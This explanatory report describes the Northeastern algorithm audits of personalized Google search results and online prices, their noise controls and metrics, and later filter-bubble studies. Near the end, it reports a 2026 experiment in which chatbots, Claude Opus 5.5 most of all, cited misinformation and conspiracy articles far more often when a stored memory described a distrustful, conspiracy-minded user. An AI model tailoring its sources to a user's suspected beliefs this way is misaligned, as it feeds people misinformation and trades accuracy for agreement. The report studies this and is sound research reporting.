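# The Northeastern University audits of personalized search results and online prices

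## The researchers, their question and how they separated personalization from noise

Between 2012 and 2015, a group at Northeastern University in Boston tested whether Google and some large shopping and travel sites showed different people different results and prices. The companies published little about how they tailored their pages, so the researchers sent in searches under controlled conditions and compared the pages that came back. Researchers call this kind of test an algorithm audit.

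Two papers report most of the work. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013) examined Google in autumn 2012 and attributed differences in an average of 11.7% of real users' results to personalization. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) applied the method to 16 shopping and travel sites in spring 2014. Sites change their software constantly, so both papers describe the web only as it was in those years.

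Aniko Hannak, then a doctoral student in computer science, was the lead author of both studies. Her adviser, Alan Mislove, and Christo Wilson were computer scientists at Northeastern, and David Lazer was a political scientist there. Hannak's dissertation, *Personalization in Online Services* (2016), describes the method that the studies share.

### Two worries

The political worry came from Eli Pariser, an activist who had run the campaigning group MoveOn. His 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* named the kind of personalization that hides information a user might need. The Northeastern papers repeat his best-known example, in which some people who searched Google for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies. Pariser told it a little differently in a May 2011 Democracy Now! interview, *Eli Pariser on "The Filter Bubble"*.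 He said he had asked two friends to google "Egypt", and one saw pages about the protests while the other saw nothing about them in the top ten links.

The existing evidence came from a handful of people comparing screens. Hannak notes that journalists who tried to reproduce Pariser's examples got almost identical pages from accounts with vastly different search histories. Google had announced in 2009 that it was personalizing results for everyone, with or without an account. In a 2011 blog post, the company listed language, location, past searches and social connections as inputs, but did not say how much any of them changed the results.

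There was stronger evidence for the commercial worry. Mattioli (2012) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* that the travel agency Orbitz had begun showing Mac users different, and sometimes more expensive, hotels than Windows users. Orbitz had found that Mac users spent $20 to $30 more a night, and the average booking on the site was around $100. In the newspaper's own searches, the first page of Miami Beach hotels was about 11% more expensive on a Mac than on a Windows computer, and the first page for Baton Rouge was 13% more expensive. Results for Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston were the same on both.

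Orbitz executives confirmed the experiment but said the company did not show the same room at different prices. The later audit uses this distinction throughout. Price steering means changing which products appear, or their order, so that some people see more expensive or cheaper ones first. Price discrimination means showing different people different prices for the same product. Orbitz told the Northeastern team that it had dropped the Mac ranking after a month, and Hannak says outsiders had no tools to check such a statement.

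### Sources of noise and their remedies

The newspaper's two screens would have proved little without the confirmation from Orbitz, because two people can search for the same thing and get different pages even from a site that doesn't personalize its results.

In their 2014 paper, Hannak and colleagues count a difference as personalization only if it results from something the user's device sends with the request, such as a cookie, the IP address, or the text by which a browser identifies itself and its operating system. They treat all other differences as noise. The company's motive doesn't matter, so if its mobile site lists different products merely because its engineers built that site separately, the difference still counts as personalization.

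Time is the simplest source of noise. Google constantly updates its index of the web, and shops sell out of goods and change prices, so the same search can return different results at noon and at 12:05, no matter who runs it. To control for this, the team had all its automated browsers send the same query at the same moment.

Large sites also use many data centers, and the team's tests showed that different centers could return different results for the same query. The domain name system normally determines which server a browser reaches. The researchers overrode it by writing one fixed Google address into a settings file on their machine, so every query went to the same place.

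An internet address comes from the user's side, so any difference it causes is personalization by the definition above, but it could distort an experiment about age or gender. Unless the team was testing location, it sent each browser's traffic through a separate address within a single block of 256 neighboring ones, so that any local tailoring would affect all the browsers equally. Location interfered with the Google study when nine of the 22 machines that the researchers rented in an Amazon data center in Virginia received results with British links, probably because a database wrongly placed their addresses in the United Kingdom. The team then stopped routing searches through Amazon's machines.

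One search can also influence the next, which is called the carry-over effect. From a Boston address, the researchers searched Google for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The second results page listed the Boston store, as expected, but also included results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii.

To find out how long one search affected the results of the next, Hannak and colleagues ran two browsers side by side. One searched for a first term, waited, and then searched for a second. The other searched only for the second. They repeated this 50 times with different pairs of terms and varied the wait. When "touring" followed "test" by less than ten minutes, the two browsers shared on average only seven results in ten, because the first browser was also getting pages about the Turing test. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. The team settled on a wait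 of 11 minutes between queries, so a round of 120 queries took 22 hours.

The fake accounts in the price audit searched once a minute, a pace the team chose to avoid triggering the sites' security systems. Any carry-over from one search to the next could have altered the pages, but it should have altered them all in much the same way, since every account had just made the same search.

*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit of searches for the 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections, still used these precautions, running automated browsers simultaneously within one range of internet addresses.

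Outsiders cannot switch off a site's A/B tests, which randomly assign visitors to different versions of a page, because the assignment happens inside the site. Nor can they rule out sources of noise they have not thought of. To account for both, the team used a control pair, which is two identically configured accounts or browsers that search at the same time. Because the two are identical, any difference between their pages must be noise.

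To test whether a shop treats Firefox users differently from Safari users, Hannak and colleagues would compare two Firefox browsers with one Safari browser. With only one of each, any difference might come from an A/B test that put them in different groups. The two Firefox browsers show how often pages differ for reasons other than the choice of browser. Firefox and Safari pages have to differ more often than that to count as evidence of personalization.

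In an invented example, the control pair differs on 8 results in 100, and the test account differs from its control on 20. The method attributes the difference of 12 to personalization, but it cannot identify which 12 of the 20 those are, because a result that an A/B test has moved looks the same as one that a cookie has moved. The rate of 12 in 100 is also approximate. If noise and personalization occur independently, both will affect a few results, and the true figure in this example would be nearer 13.

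A single query would give a very unreliable rate, so the researchers pooled many. In the main Google experiments of 2012, each account made 120 searches a day for seven days, or 840 pages in total.

The subtraction also assumes that chance separates the control pair as often as it separates the test account from its control. This assumption fails when a site keeps each visitor in one A/B group for weeks. If the control pair happens to land in the same group, it will show almost no noise, and a test account in another group will look personalized. The team found such fixed groups at Expedia in 2014. These groups are also hard to classify under Hannak's definition, which excludes A/B tests from personalization only if the assignment is random and independent of anything sent from the user's side, because Expedia's groups depended on the visitor's cookie.

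### Comparing two lists

Two pages can show different results, or the same results in a different order. The researchers measured these two kinds of difference separately.

The Jaccard index concerns only which results appear. It is the number of results that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct results in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. If one result in ten is replaced, the two lists share nine results out of eleven distinct ones, so the index is 9/11, or 0.82, rather than 0.9. Replacing two results lowers it to 8/12, or 0.67.

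Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighboring items that turns one list into another. Turning [a, b, c] into [c, b] takes one deletion (a) and one swap (b and c), so the distance is 2. A change at the top of the page counts no more than one at the bottom, although users give far more attention to the top.

Kendall's tau measures order alone. Take every possible pair of results and ask whether both lists rank the two the same way round. With C pairs in agreement, D pairs in disagreement and n results,

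τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for a reversed one. Standard tau requires both lists to contain the same items, so it is most useful alongside the Jaccard index. The table compares four short lists with the control list [a, b, c, d].

| Test list | Jaccard index | Edit distance | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| [a, b, c, d] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [b, a, c, d] | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
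| [a, b, c, e] | 0.6 | 1 | 1 (on the three shared results) |
| [d, c, b, a] | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The 2013 paper pairs the Jaccard index with edit distance. The price audit replaces edit distance with tau and adds nDCG, a score for how close a page comes to listing the most expensive products first. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) also switched to tau in the extended *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, but they report an average tau of 2.12 between locations on Google, which is impossible because tau cannot exceed 1. The 2013 paper gives the same number as an edit distance, so the 2017 figure is surely a mislabeled edit distance.

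The extended paper also reports how large the noise was. Two identical Firefox browsers with no history ran the 120 queries on Google every day for a week. Their average Jaccard index was 0.998, so they got practically the same results, but their average tau was only 0.88. On a page of ten results, which has 45 possible pairs, a tau of 0.88 means that two or three pairs were in the opposite order. Anyone comparing the two screens by eye could easily have mistaken this reordering for personalization.

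All three measures compare the addresses of results, not their content. Two news sites carrying the same story count as different, and so do a protest report and a travel agency's page. The measures therefore provide only indirect evidence about filter bubbles. A small difference would make the worry less plausible, but a large one would not show that anybody had missed anything important. The group later also scored the partisanship of Google results, and its project page, *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*, reports no evidence that personalization created filter bubbles there.

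### Real users, then fake accounts

The researchers asked how much personalization people actually encountered and what triggered it. They could not answer both questions with a single experiment, so they ran each audit in two stages.

In the first stage, the team hired real people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 200 testing Google and 300 testing the shopping and travel sites. The participants routed their browsers through a server that the researchers controlled and opened a page that automatically ran a set list of searches. Each search carried the cookies already in the person's browser. Whenever the server detected a search, it launched two automated browsers with little or no history to make the same search at the same time. Differences between the two automated browsers' results measured the noise, and any extra difference between their results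 and the person's was personalization.

The participants' results showed how much personalization occurred but not what caused it, because participants differed in browser, home town and purchase history, and the effects of these couldn't be separated. In the price audit, the researchers also recorded participants' cookies, but these didn't help identify the cause. Most cookies are random strings of characters, and content embedded in other websites can set a shop's cookie on the computer of someone who has never visited the shop.

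The second stage used fake accounts, whose whole history the researchers knew because they had created it. For each feature they tested, they made one account per value and duplicated one of them as a control. The gender test on Google used a male account, a female account, one marked "other", and a second female account as the control. Apart from the feature under test, the accounts shared one profile, by default a 27-year-old woman using the Chrome browser on Windows 7. To keep Google from detecting the accounts, the researchers gave each one a name and a picture and read the welcome emails. As far as they could tell, Google flagged none of the accounts.

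This control is limited because the fake accounts had only days of activity, while real ones might have years. Personalization that depends on a long history, or on several features together, could easily fail to appear. This probably happened in the 2014 audit, where real users of Newegg and Sears received pages that differed by more than the noise, but none of the fake accounts reproduced the effect.

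Both papers state that the method "cannot claim the absence of personalization". A single feature that changes results by more than the noise shows that personalization is present, but to show that it is absent, the team would have had to test every feature and every combination of features on every query. In 2012 it had not yet tested searches from mobile phones, or accounts that made heavy use of Gmail or Google Maps. Even a feature that the researchers did test could have had a real effect too small to distinguish from the differences between the results for two identical accounts.

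## The audits of Google search results, 2012 to 2015

In autumn 2012 the Northeastern team paid 200 people $2 each to run 80 Google searches from their own browsers. All lived in the United States and stayed logged in to a Google account during the test. The team drew 50 of the searches at random from its standard list of 120 and chose the other 30 itself. The standard list combined popular Google searches of 2011 with health topics from WebMD, and included "Obama Jobs Plan", clothing brands and diseases. Two automated browsers, logged in to new accounts, repeated each search.

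### The gap of 11.7%

For each position on the page, Hannak and colleagues measured how often a participant's result differed from a fresh account's, and how often the two fresh accounts differed from each other. The first rate was higher by 11.7 percentage points on average, and this gap is the study's headline figure. It is not the share of users who got tailored pages or the share of all results that differed, which was larger because it included noise. The gap also depends on the choice of queries, and would probably have been larger if the list had included more shops and smaller if it had included more diseases.

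The ten queries with the most personalization were "gap", "hollister", "hgtv", "boomerang", "home depot", "greece", "pottery barn", "human rights", "h2o" and "nike". Among the ten with the least were "what is gout", "what is lupus", "gila monster facts", "ipad 2" and "maytag refrigerator". Store names rank high because Google listed different branches for different people. Every search reached Google from the same internet address, so the company must have inferred people's locations from something else, probably their accounts or cookies.

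The researchers call 11.7% a lower bound. Google refused encrypted (HTTPS) searches that came through a proxy server like theirs, so the participants' searches went over plain HTTP, while the fresh accounts used HTTPS. Google's HTTP pages carried a notice that some types of personalization were unavailable there. If participants were missing some personalization, the true gap should have been wider.

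But the same mismatch could have inflated the gap. Both controls used HTTPS, so any difference caused by the protocol would appear between participants and controls but not between the two controls. Subtracting the difference between the controls would not remove it, and it would be counted as personalization. In the 2017 extension of the study, Hannak and colleagues report a pilot that found such a difference. The two identical Firefox browsers that had a Jaccard index of 0.998 both used HTTPS. A third ran the same queries over HTTP, and the average index between the HTTP and HTTPS results was 0.95. On pages of ten results, 0.95 corresponds to one replaced result on roughly every fourth page.

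The researchers concluded that noise caused more variation than the protocol did. This holds for the order of results, where noise lowered Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.88 and the protocol lowered it further to 0.79. But the protocol had more effect on which results appeared, lowering the Jaccard index by a further 0.048 after noise had lowered it by 0.002. The control pair removes noise from the 11.7% but leaves the protocol's effect in, so the figure could be too high or too low and can't be treated as a lower bound. Outsiders can't redo the calculation because Hannak and colleagues withheld the participants' pages to protect their privacy, though they published their code and the fake accounts' pages.

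### The search for causes

To find out what triggered personalization, the team turned to fake accounts that differed in one feature at a time.

| Feature | Values compared | Effect on Google in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Login and cookies | Logged in, logged out, no cookies | Same results in a different order |
| Browser | Chrome, Firefox, Safari, two versions of Internet Explorer | None above noise |
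| Operating system | Windows XP, Windows 7, OS X, Linux | None above noise |
| Location of internet address | Ten US states | Different results and order |
| Age in profile | 15 to 65, in steps of ten years | None above noise |
| Gender in profile | Female, male, other | None above noise |
| Search, click and browsing history | 20 demographic groups | None above noise |

A logged-in account received the same results as a browser that rejected cookies, with about two changes in their order. The difference was smaller for a logged-out browser that kept its cookies. Location had a stronger effect. Results for accounts in different states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 and an average edit distance of 2.12. The researchers describe this as a difference of about one result per page, though on pages of exactly ten results, that Jaccard index corresponds to an average of one replacement every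 two pages. For "pier one", a furnishings chain, the California account got a local news story about a store opening, while the Massachusetts account got links to maps and listings of nearby branches.

These two effects cannot explain the 11.7%, because participants and controls were all logged in and all searched from the same internet address. When Hannak and colleagues inspected the most personalized pages by hand, most of the differences on Google concerned location, but Google must have obtained the location in a different way than in the fake-account test. The experiments do not show how much of the gap came from location, years of personal history or the protocol.

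The most elaborate tests examined the effect of search and browsing history. The researchers assigned each of 20 accounts to a group, such as people under 18 or people earning over $150,000 a year, and used lists published by the web analytics firm Quantcast of sites especially popular with that group. In one experiment, the accounts searched for the names of 100 of these sites a day before running the standard queries; in another, they also clicked on the matching results; and in a third, they browsed five pages on each of 50 sites. None of these activities changed the accounts' results by more than the noise.

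Such a mixed history may have given Google too little evidence of a user's preferences, so the 2017 extension added a much simpler test. Hannak and colleagues had each of ten accounts click on one well-known news site, such as Fox News, whenever it appeared in the top ten results. Each account made 24 news searches a day for 30 days, while a control account made the same searches and clicked on nothing. The favored sites ranked practically the same for these accounts as for the control, and the difference didn't grow over the month.

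This was surprising because Google had listed past searches among its inputs. The researchers suggest that history may matter only for a few minutes, through the carry-over effect. Their main experiments could not have detected this because the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries to prevent it. The clicking test makes a crude form of the filter bubble unlikely for 2012 and 2013, but a month of clicks is little history compared with a real account's.

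### Position on the page and political topics

Pooling the login and location experiments, Hannak and colleagues found that the first result differed from the control's in 5% of cases. The rate was higher further down the page, peaking at 33% at rank 7. These rates include noise, but at every rank they were more than twice as high as in the experiments that found no personalization. When the top result changed, the new one came from rank 2 in 73% of cases, and the old one dropped off the first page in 18%.

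Part of the rise in differences at lower ranks comes from comparing the results position by position. One extra result at rank 3 moves everything below it down a place, so the comparison counts a change at every later rank as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that Google rarely altered its top result than that it tailored the lower ones more heavily.

The 2013 paper also ranks politics as the most personalized of its 12 query categories. This would bear directly on Pariser's worry, but politics may simply have been the noisiest category. The ranking doesn't subtract noise, and it pools all the fake-account experiments, including those on browser, age and gender that had found no effect. Results for political queries also changed unusually fast from day to day. The test with real users did subtract noise, and the queries that stood out there were shops and brands, apart from "greece"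 and "human rights".

The extension has better evidence on news. Google sometimes inserted a box of news links into its results. Whenever a test account and its control both received a box, Hannak and colleagues found practically the same links in the same order, regardless of location, login or history.

The extension also covered two other search engines. On Microsoft's Bing, 100 paid users produced a gap of 15.8 points, and there was no mismatch between HTTP and HTTPS. Several of Bing's most personalized queries were political, among them "job creation", "tax cuts" and "abortion", while "gap" and "hollister" were among the least personalized. As on Google, only login and location measurably changed the fake accounts' results, although on Bing cookies changed which results appeared as well as their order. The average Jaccard index between states was 0.87. The paper gives the corresponding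 Kendall's tau as 1.94, but tau cannot exceed 1, so this figure, like the 2.12 given for Google, is probably an edit distance. The researchers warn against comparing search engines directly, because the engines may differ in the topics they cover.

DuckDuckGo, which promises not to tailor results, had no accounts or tracking cookies to test. Its results were essentially identical across browsers and states, so it served mainly as a baseline.

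### Location at closer range

Location can indicate a person's income, race or party, so a search engine that tailors results only by place could still separate people by those traits. *Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) examined this possibility on the mobile version of Google. The team's automated browsers supplied false GPS coordinates for 59 places: the centers of 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts in Cuyahoga County, Ohio. (The paper elsewhere gives totals of 66 and 75, but its breakdown adds up to 59.) When the team sent the same coordinates from 50 machines around the country, 94% of the results were identical, so Google was relying mostly on the coordinates rather than the machines' IP addresses.

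The 240 queries were 33 local terms such as "bank" and "KFC", 87 controversial topics such as "gay marriage" and "offshore drilling", and 120 names of politicians. Each query ran for five days at each of the three scales, in duplicate to measure the noise.

After the noise was subtracted, 18% to 34% of results for local terms depended on location, and the edit distance was between 6 and 10. The differences grew with distance, and the sharpest increase was from voting districts about a mile apart to counties about 100 miles apart. Results for general words such as "school" varied more than results for brand names such as "Starbucks". Maps caused only 18% to 27% of the differences, and most of the rest were in ordinary web results.

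Search results for controversial topics and politicians differed so little beyond the noise that the researchers hesitated to call the differences personalization. Results varied more for politicians with common names, such as "Tim Ryan", where Google may have been unable to tell which person the user meant. Among the controversial terms, results varied most for "health", "republican party" and "politics".

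Local searches were also very noisy. Two browsers with the same coordinates often got substantially different pages at the same moment, which puzzled the researchers because both had reported their exact location to Google.

Some of the voting districts received unusually similar results. Kliman-Silver and colleagues checked whether the distance between them or any of 25 demographic features, including poverty, education, ethnic composition and income, explained the similarity, and found that none did. They concluded that Google did not appear to use demographics to tailor results by location. That conclusion rests on only fifteen districts in one county, so they could easily have missed a weak relationship. Still, the study gives little support to the idea of a geographic filter bubble in politics, because political results hardly changed with location.

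### Later tests of the filter bubble

The 2012 participants did not choose their own searches, and the proxy interfered with Google's encryption. In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) replaced the proxy with a Chrome extension installed in 187 people's browsers. In the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the extension ran political searches in a normal window and an incognito window at the same time. The incognito window did not use the person's existing cookies, so the researchers could compare personalized and unpersonalized pages on the same computer.

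Differences were fairly small. They were 19.3% greater, in relative terms, for people logged in to Google and did not vary significantly by political party. They did vary with people's opinion of Trump, but were largest among people with only mildly positive or mildly negative views, which partisan bubbles don't easily explain. Unlike the 2012 audit, Robertson and colleagues' study did not measure noise, because it had no second incognito window, so the overall level of personalization is uncertain. Comparisons between groups are less affected, provided that the noise was similar for everyone.

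DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google, published its own test in 2018. According to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'*, 87 US adults searched for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at the same time, and their results varied significantly. Google disputed the conclusion. The Northeastern audits had shown that even identical browsers could receive different results, so variation between people is weak evidence of personalization on its own.

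A larger Northeastern study, which Robertson and colleagues published in Nature in 2023, followed what people did on Google during two US election cycles. Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*, gives the sample as 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020. Participants' politics were weakly and inconsistently related to how many partisan and unreliable news sources Google showed them, and more consistently related to which results they chose to follow. This is stronger evidence against the filter bubble than the earlier tests because it covers what people saw in everyday use. *More of the Same*, a study with 1,598 US participants, found the opposite of a bubble, with Google, YouTube and other platforms tending to show everyone much the same top results for newsworthy topics.

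Two studies that used automated browsers partly disagree. In *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022) ran 150 automated browsers in 25 US cities for several months, giving them differing political leanings and realistic browsing and search histories. Google favored local news sites and sites that the browser had visited before. The month of clicking had not produced a preference for previously visited sites. Google may have changed in the intervening years, or the longer and more varied histories may have made the difference.

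For *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), Damião, Reis and colleagues used automated browsers in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York in 2024 to search Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo about the Israel-Palestine conflict. Location and browsing history both affected the results, and searches about the conflict varied more than searches such as "how to tie a tie". Browsing history made a significant difference on Google and DuckDuckGo, although both companies say they don't use it to tailor results. For Google, this contradicts the Northeastern team's earlier null results, but the 2024 test of browsing history used only ten queries. Differences between countries are weaker evidence of a filter bubble than differences between neighbors, because local-language media and local events would produce some of them anyway.

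### Answers written by AI

Researchers have adapted the old method to chatbots, which answer questions and cite a few web pages. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 300 consumer questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from different places, asking each question twice. They measured how much the cited sources overlapped between identical requests, then subtracted the overlap between requests from different places. A score of 0 means that location had no effect beyond noise.

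When Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT a US city as the user's location, its sources for "near me" questions differed between cities by 0.14, while those for questions unrelated to place did not differ. The internet address had no effect. Gemini's sources depended on the country of the internet address, not on declared coordinates, and differed between countries by 0.23 even for questions such as "best robot vacuum". An audit that controlled only the internet address, as the 2012 study did, would therefore have missed ChatGPT's use of location. Noise is also a much bigger problem, since two identical "near me" requests to ChatGPT shared only 23% of the businesses they recommended. Chen and Koudas mostly tested small models through the companies' programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

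Chatbots can also store facts about a user and supply them to the model in later conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how one such memory affected six OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using the same ten search results each time a question was repeated, and Hagar matched each answer given with a memory to one given without. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right, by about one swapped source in every five answers. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and not statistically significant. A placebo note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

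The most worrying result came from a memory describing a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing an article with misinformation or a conspiracy theory by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited one. The models did not necessarily endorse the articles they cited. Hagar also wrote the memories himself and used a purpose-built test system, so the experiment doesn't establish how often commercial chatbots form such memories or act on them.

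Comparing cited sources captures only some of the ways a chatbot's answers can differ between users. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that a chatbot may also adjust its tone, framing and assumptions to the user. Two people could get the same sources but read quite different accounts of them, and the Jaccard index and Kendall's tau would not detect the difference.

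## The 2014 audit of prices and rankings on 16 shopping and travel sites

In spring 2014, Hannak and colleagues tested ten retailers and six travel sites for price discrimination (charging some customers more for the same product) and price steering (drawing some customers toward expensive products). Search engine companies may tailor results only to make them more useful, but shops have another possible motive, because they can earn more through either practice.

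Price discrimination is generally legal in the United States. The paper explains that the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, also known as the Anti-Price Discrimination Act, covers manufacturers and distributors, not businesses that sell to consumers. The researchers thought it unclear whether a shop could legally set prices by race, religion or gender. Shoppers happily accept many forms of price discrimination, including coupons, student discounts and members-only prices.

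Differential pricing can help buyers. The White House's *The Economics of Big Data and Differential Pricing* (2015) points out that a seller who charges by ability to pay can serve people who could not afford a single standard price, as colleges do with need-based financial aid. The White House economists worried more about buyers who do not know how sellers use information about them.

The 2014 paper reverses two economic terms when explaining this, calling people who can afford higher prices "elastic" and people on tight budgets "inelastic". Elastic demand falls sharply when the price rises, so shoppers on tight budgets usually have more elastic demand. Hannak uses the terms correctly in her dissertation.

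### The sites, the searches and a score for expensive pages

The retailers were Best Buy, CDW, Home Depot, JCPenney, Macy's, Newegg, Office Depot, Sears, Staples and Walmart. The travel sites were Cheaptickets, Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline and Travelocity, where the team looked at hotels and rental cars. Hannak and colleagues left out Amazon because many independent merchants sell there, which would have made Amazon's own pricing hard to isolate. They also left out air fares, partly because an earlier study of 25 airlines' websites had found no price discrimination.

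The team ran 20 searches on each site. At JCPenney these included "pillows" and "sunglasses". On the travel sites, the team searched for ten cities, from Miami to Bangkok, with a four-day and an eleven-day booking in each. It recorded the prices on the results page, before tax and shipping, so the audit did not cover coupons and charges that appear only at checkout.

The 300 volunteers worked in three groups of 100, one each for retailers, hotels and rental cars. They each received $1 for about 45 minutes of automatic searching. Two automated browsers without cookies repeated every search from the same internet address in Boston.

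The Jaccard index and Kendall's tau can detect that two pages differ, but not which page is more expensive. For that the team borrowed nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, from research on search engines. The calculation adds up the prices on a page and gives less weight to lower positions. If p₁ is the price of the first item, p₂ that of the second, and so on down to position k,

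DCG = p₁ + p₂/log₂(2) + p₃/log₂(3) + … + pₖ/log₂(k)

nDCG = DCG of the page / DCG of the most expensive possible page

The researchers built the most expensive possible page by pooling all the products that the compared browsers had received for a query and sorting them from most to least expensive.

Suppose a site lists three hotels at $300, $200 and $100. If the most expensive comes first, the DCG is 300 + 200 + 100/1.585, or about 563, and the nDCG is 1. If the cheapest comes first, the DCG is 100 + 200 + 300/1.585, or about 489, and the nDCG is 489/563, or 0.87. A complete reversal lowers the score by only 0.13, so small differences in nDCG can matter. The formula gives the first two positions equal weight, because log₂(2) is 1, so swapping the top two hotels would leave the score unchanged.

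A page can have a higher nDCG because it puts its expensive products first or because it contains more expensive products. The paper's formal definition of price steering is broader and covers any difference in products or order, but in practice Hannak and colleagues called a difference steering only if the nDCG changed too.

### What the volunteers saw

Most sites showed the volunteers almost the same prices as the automated browsers. Prices typically differed for fewer than 0.5% of products, and the highest rate on any site was 3.6%. On Home Depot, Sears and several travel sites, the rate was above 0.5% and also higher than the rate at which the two automated browsers' prices differed from each other.

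When prices differed noticeably, the volunteers saw higher prices on average than the automated browsers received at every site. One volunteer saw a hotel priced at $633 when both automated browsers received a price of $565, a difference of 12%. Some prices differed by hundreds of dollars.

The price differences were concentrated among a few volunteers. Depending on the site, between 2% and 12% of volunteers saw different prices on more than 0.5% of products, and many of these people saw differences on more than one site. The researchers took this as a sign that the sites were reacting to something these people had in common. Some of the overlap could instead be due to shared ownership, since one company ran Cheaptickets and Orbitz and another ran Expedia and Hotels.com.

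Rankings differed by more than the noise at Newegg, Sears, Walmart and Priceline. Sears was the only site where the order was related to price, and volunteers there saw cheaper products near the top. Sears customers could therefore see a cheaper selection and still face a higher price for a particular item.

The paper gives the number of sites that personalized the volunteers' results as nine in its abstract and eight in its introduction. Nine is probably right, because the results section reports four retailers and five travel sites. In The Conversation's *Buyer beware online shopping prices vary user to user*, Christo Wilson lists seven sites where volunteers' prices varied: Home Depot, Sears, Cheaptickets, Orbitz, Priceline, Expedia and Travelocity. The other two are Newegg and Walmart, where only the results or their order differed.

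### Fake shoppers and cancelled bookings

To look for causes, the team ran the same 20 searches every day from fake accounts. It tested five features: cookies and login, operating system, browser, past clicks, and past purchases. Most of the more than 360 resulting graphs showed no steering or discrimination, but seven sites responded to at least one of the features.

To build a purchase history at the retailers, the researchers would have had to order goods and send them back. Building one was easier on travel sites, because Expedia, Hotels.com, Priceline and Travelocity offered some hotel rooms that guests paid for on arrival, and all five car-rental sites took reservations without payment.

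The team opened six accounts on each of these sites and left two idle as controls. Every night for a week, it used one account to click on the most expensive result and another to click on the cheapest. It used the remaining two to book the most expensive and the cheapest results. The hotel rooms booked averaged $329 a night on the first of these two accounts and $108 on the second. The team used separate credit cards that had never paid for travel, booked no more than one room in any hotel, chose dates at least a month away and cancelled all the bookings at the end.

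Only Priceline changed its results based on an account's clicks and bookings. Accounts that had clicked on or booked cheap hotels got slightly different hotels in a very different order, while accounts that had chosen expensive ones got results similar to the controls'. The new order was unrelated to price, and the researchers found no other pattern when they inspected the pages. They also found no price discrimination based on these histories. However, the histories covered only a week of bookings, and the hotel test did not include Cheaptickets or Orbitz.

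### Member discounts at Cheaptickets and Orbitz

Logging in to Cheaptickets or Orbitz changed the price of about 5% of hotels, which were on average $12 cheaper for members. It also replaced about two of the 25 hotels on a page, but the hotels near the top were no more or less expensive. The discounts carried a "Members Only" label, so the researchers could confirm by eye that their automated method had detected real price differences.

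In the Wall Street Journal article *Why You Can't Trust You're Getting the Best Deal Online*, Dwoskin (2014) reported that the two sites charged some people an average of $12 more a night if they were not logged in. The article doesn't mention that this affected only 5% of hotels, so a reader could easily think it applied to all of them.

Orbitz confirmed the discounts but objected to a draft of the paper that called price discrimination "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed the phrase. Its vice president for corporate affairs, Chris Chiames, told Dwoskin that hotels set some of the deals themselves. He also asked why a handful of exceptions in thousands of hotel searches deserved a news story, and compared them to a Kmart "blue light special", a brief sale for whoever is in the store. The comparison is reasonable for a labeled discount that anyone can get by opening a free account.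 The audit found no sign that Orbitz still ranked hotels differently for Mac users, as it had tried in 2012.

### Mobile shoppers at Travelocity and Home Depot

Travelocity charged iPhone users about $15 less for some hotels without indicating the discount on the page. The paper says this affected about 5% of hotels, "or 5 out 50 per page", but five in 50 is 10%. Hannak's dissertation repeats the inconsistency, so the true share is uncertain. Science News corrected its article *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits*, which had first said the discount applied to hotel prices on average.

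An account posing as an Android phone got no discount, but Travelocity told Hannak in November 2014 that it gave discounts on all mobile devices. It told Wilson that it wanted people to use the site more and install its app. Either the company had extended the offer since the spring or the Android test had missed it. A missed discount would show why the team did not treat a negative result as proof of absence.

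On most days, Home Depot's mobile and desktop results had almost no products in common, and the mobile products were more expensive, as measured by their higher nDCG. In *Online Personalization Means Prices Are Tailored to You, Too*, Intagliata quotes Wilson's example of a search for a table, which might return a plastic folding table on a desktop and a mahogany dining table on a phone. Oddly, Home Depot sent every browser the same products on a few days, including April 22.

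Dwoskin reported that the products shown to mobile users were "roughly $100 more expensive". The paper does not give this figure and reports only nDCG scores for this comparison. Wilson's article in The Conversation gives average prices of $120 per item on desktops and $230 on mobile devices, a gap of $110. Dwoskin's figure is therefore about right as a difference between two selections of goods, but it does not mean that anyone paid $100 more for the same item. The averages may also come from pages of unequal length. Wilson says that mobile users received 48 results and desktop users 24, but according to the paper only iPhones received 48 and Android phones received 24.

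The paper found a much smaller effect for identical products. The Android account saw different prices on about 6% of products, or one or two per page, and the average difference was 41 cents. The researchers could not explain these differences. Though small, they contradict Dwoskin's article, which says that Home Depot did not vary the price of identical products at all.

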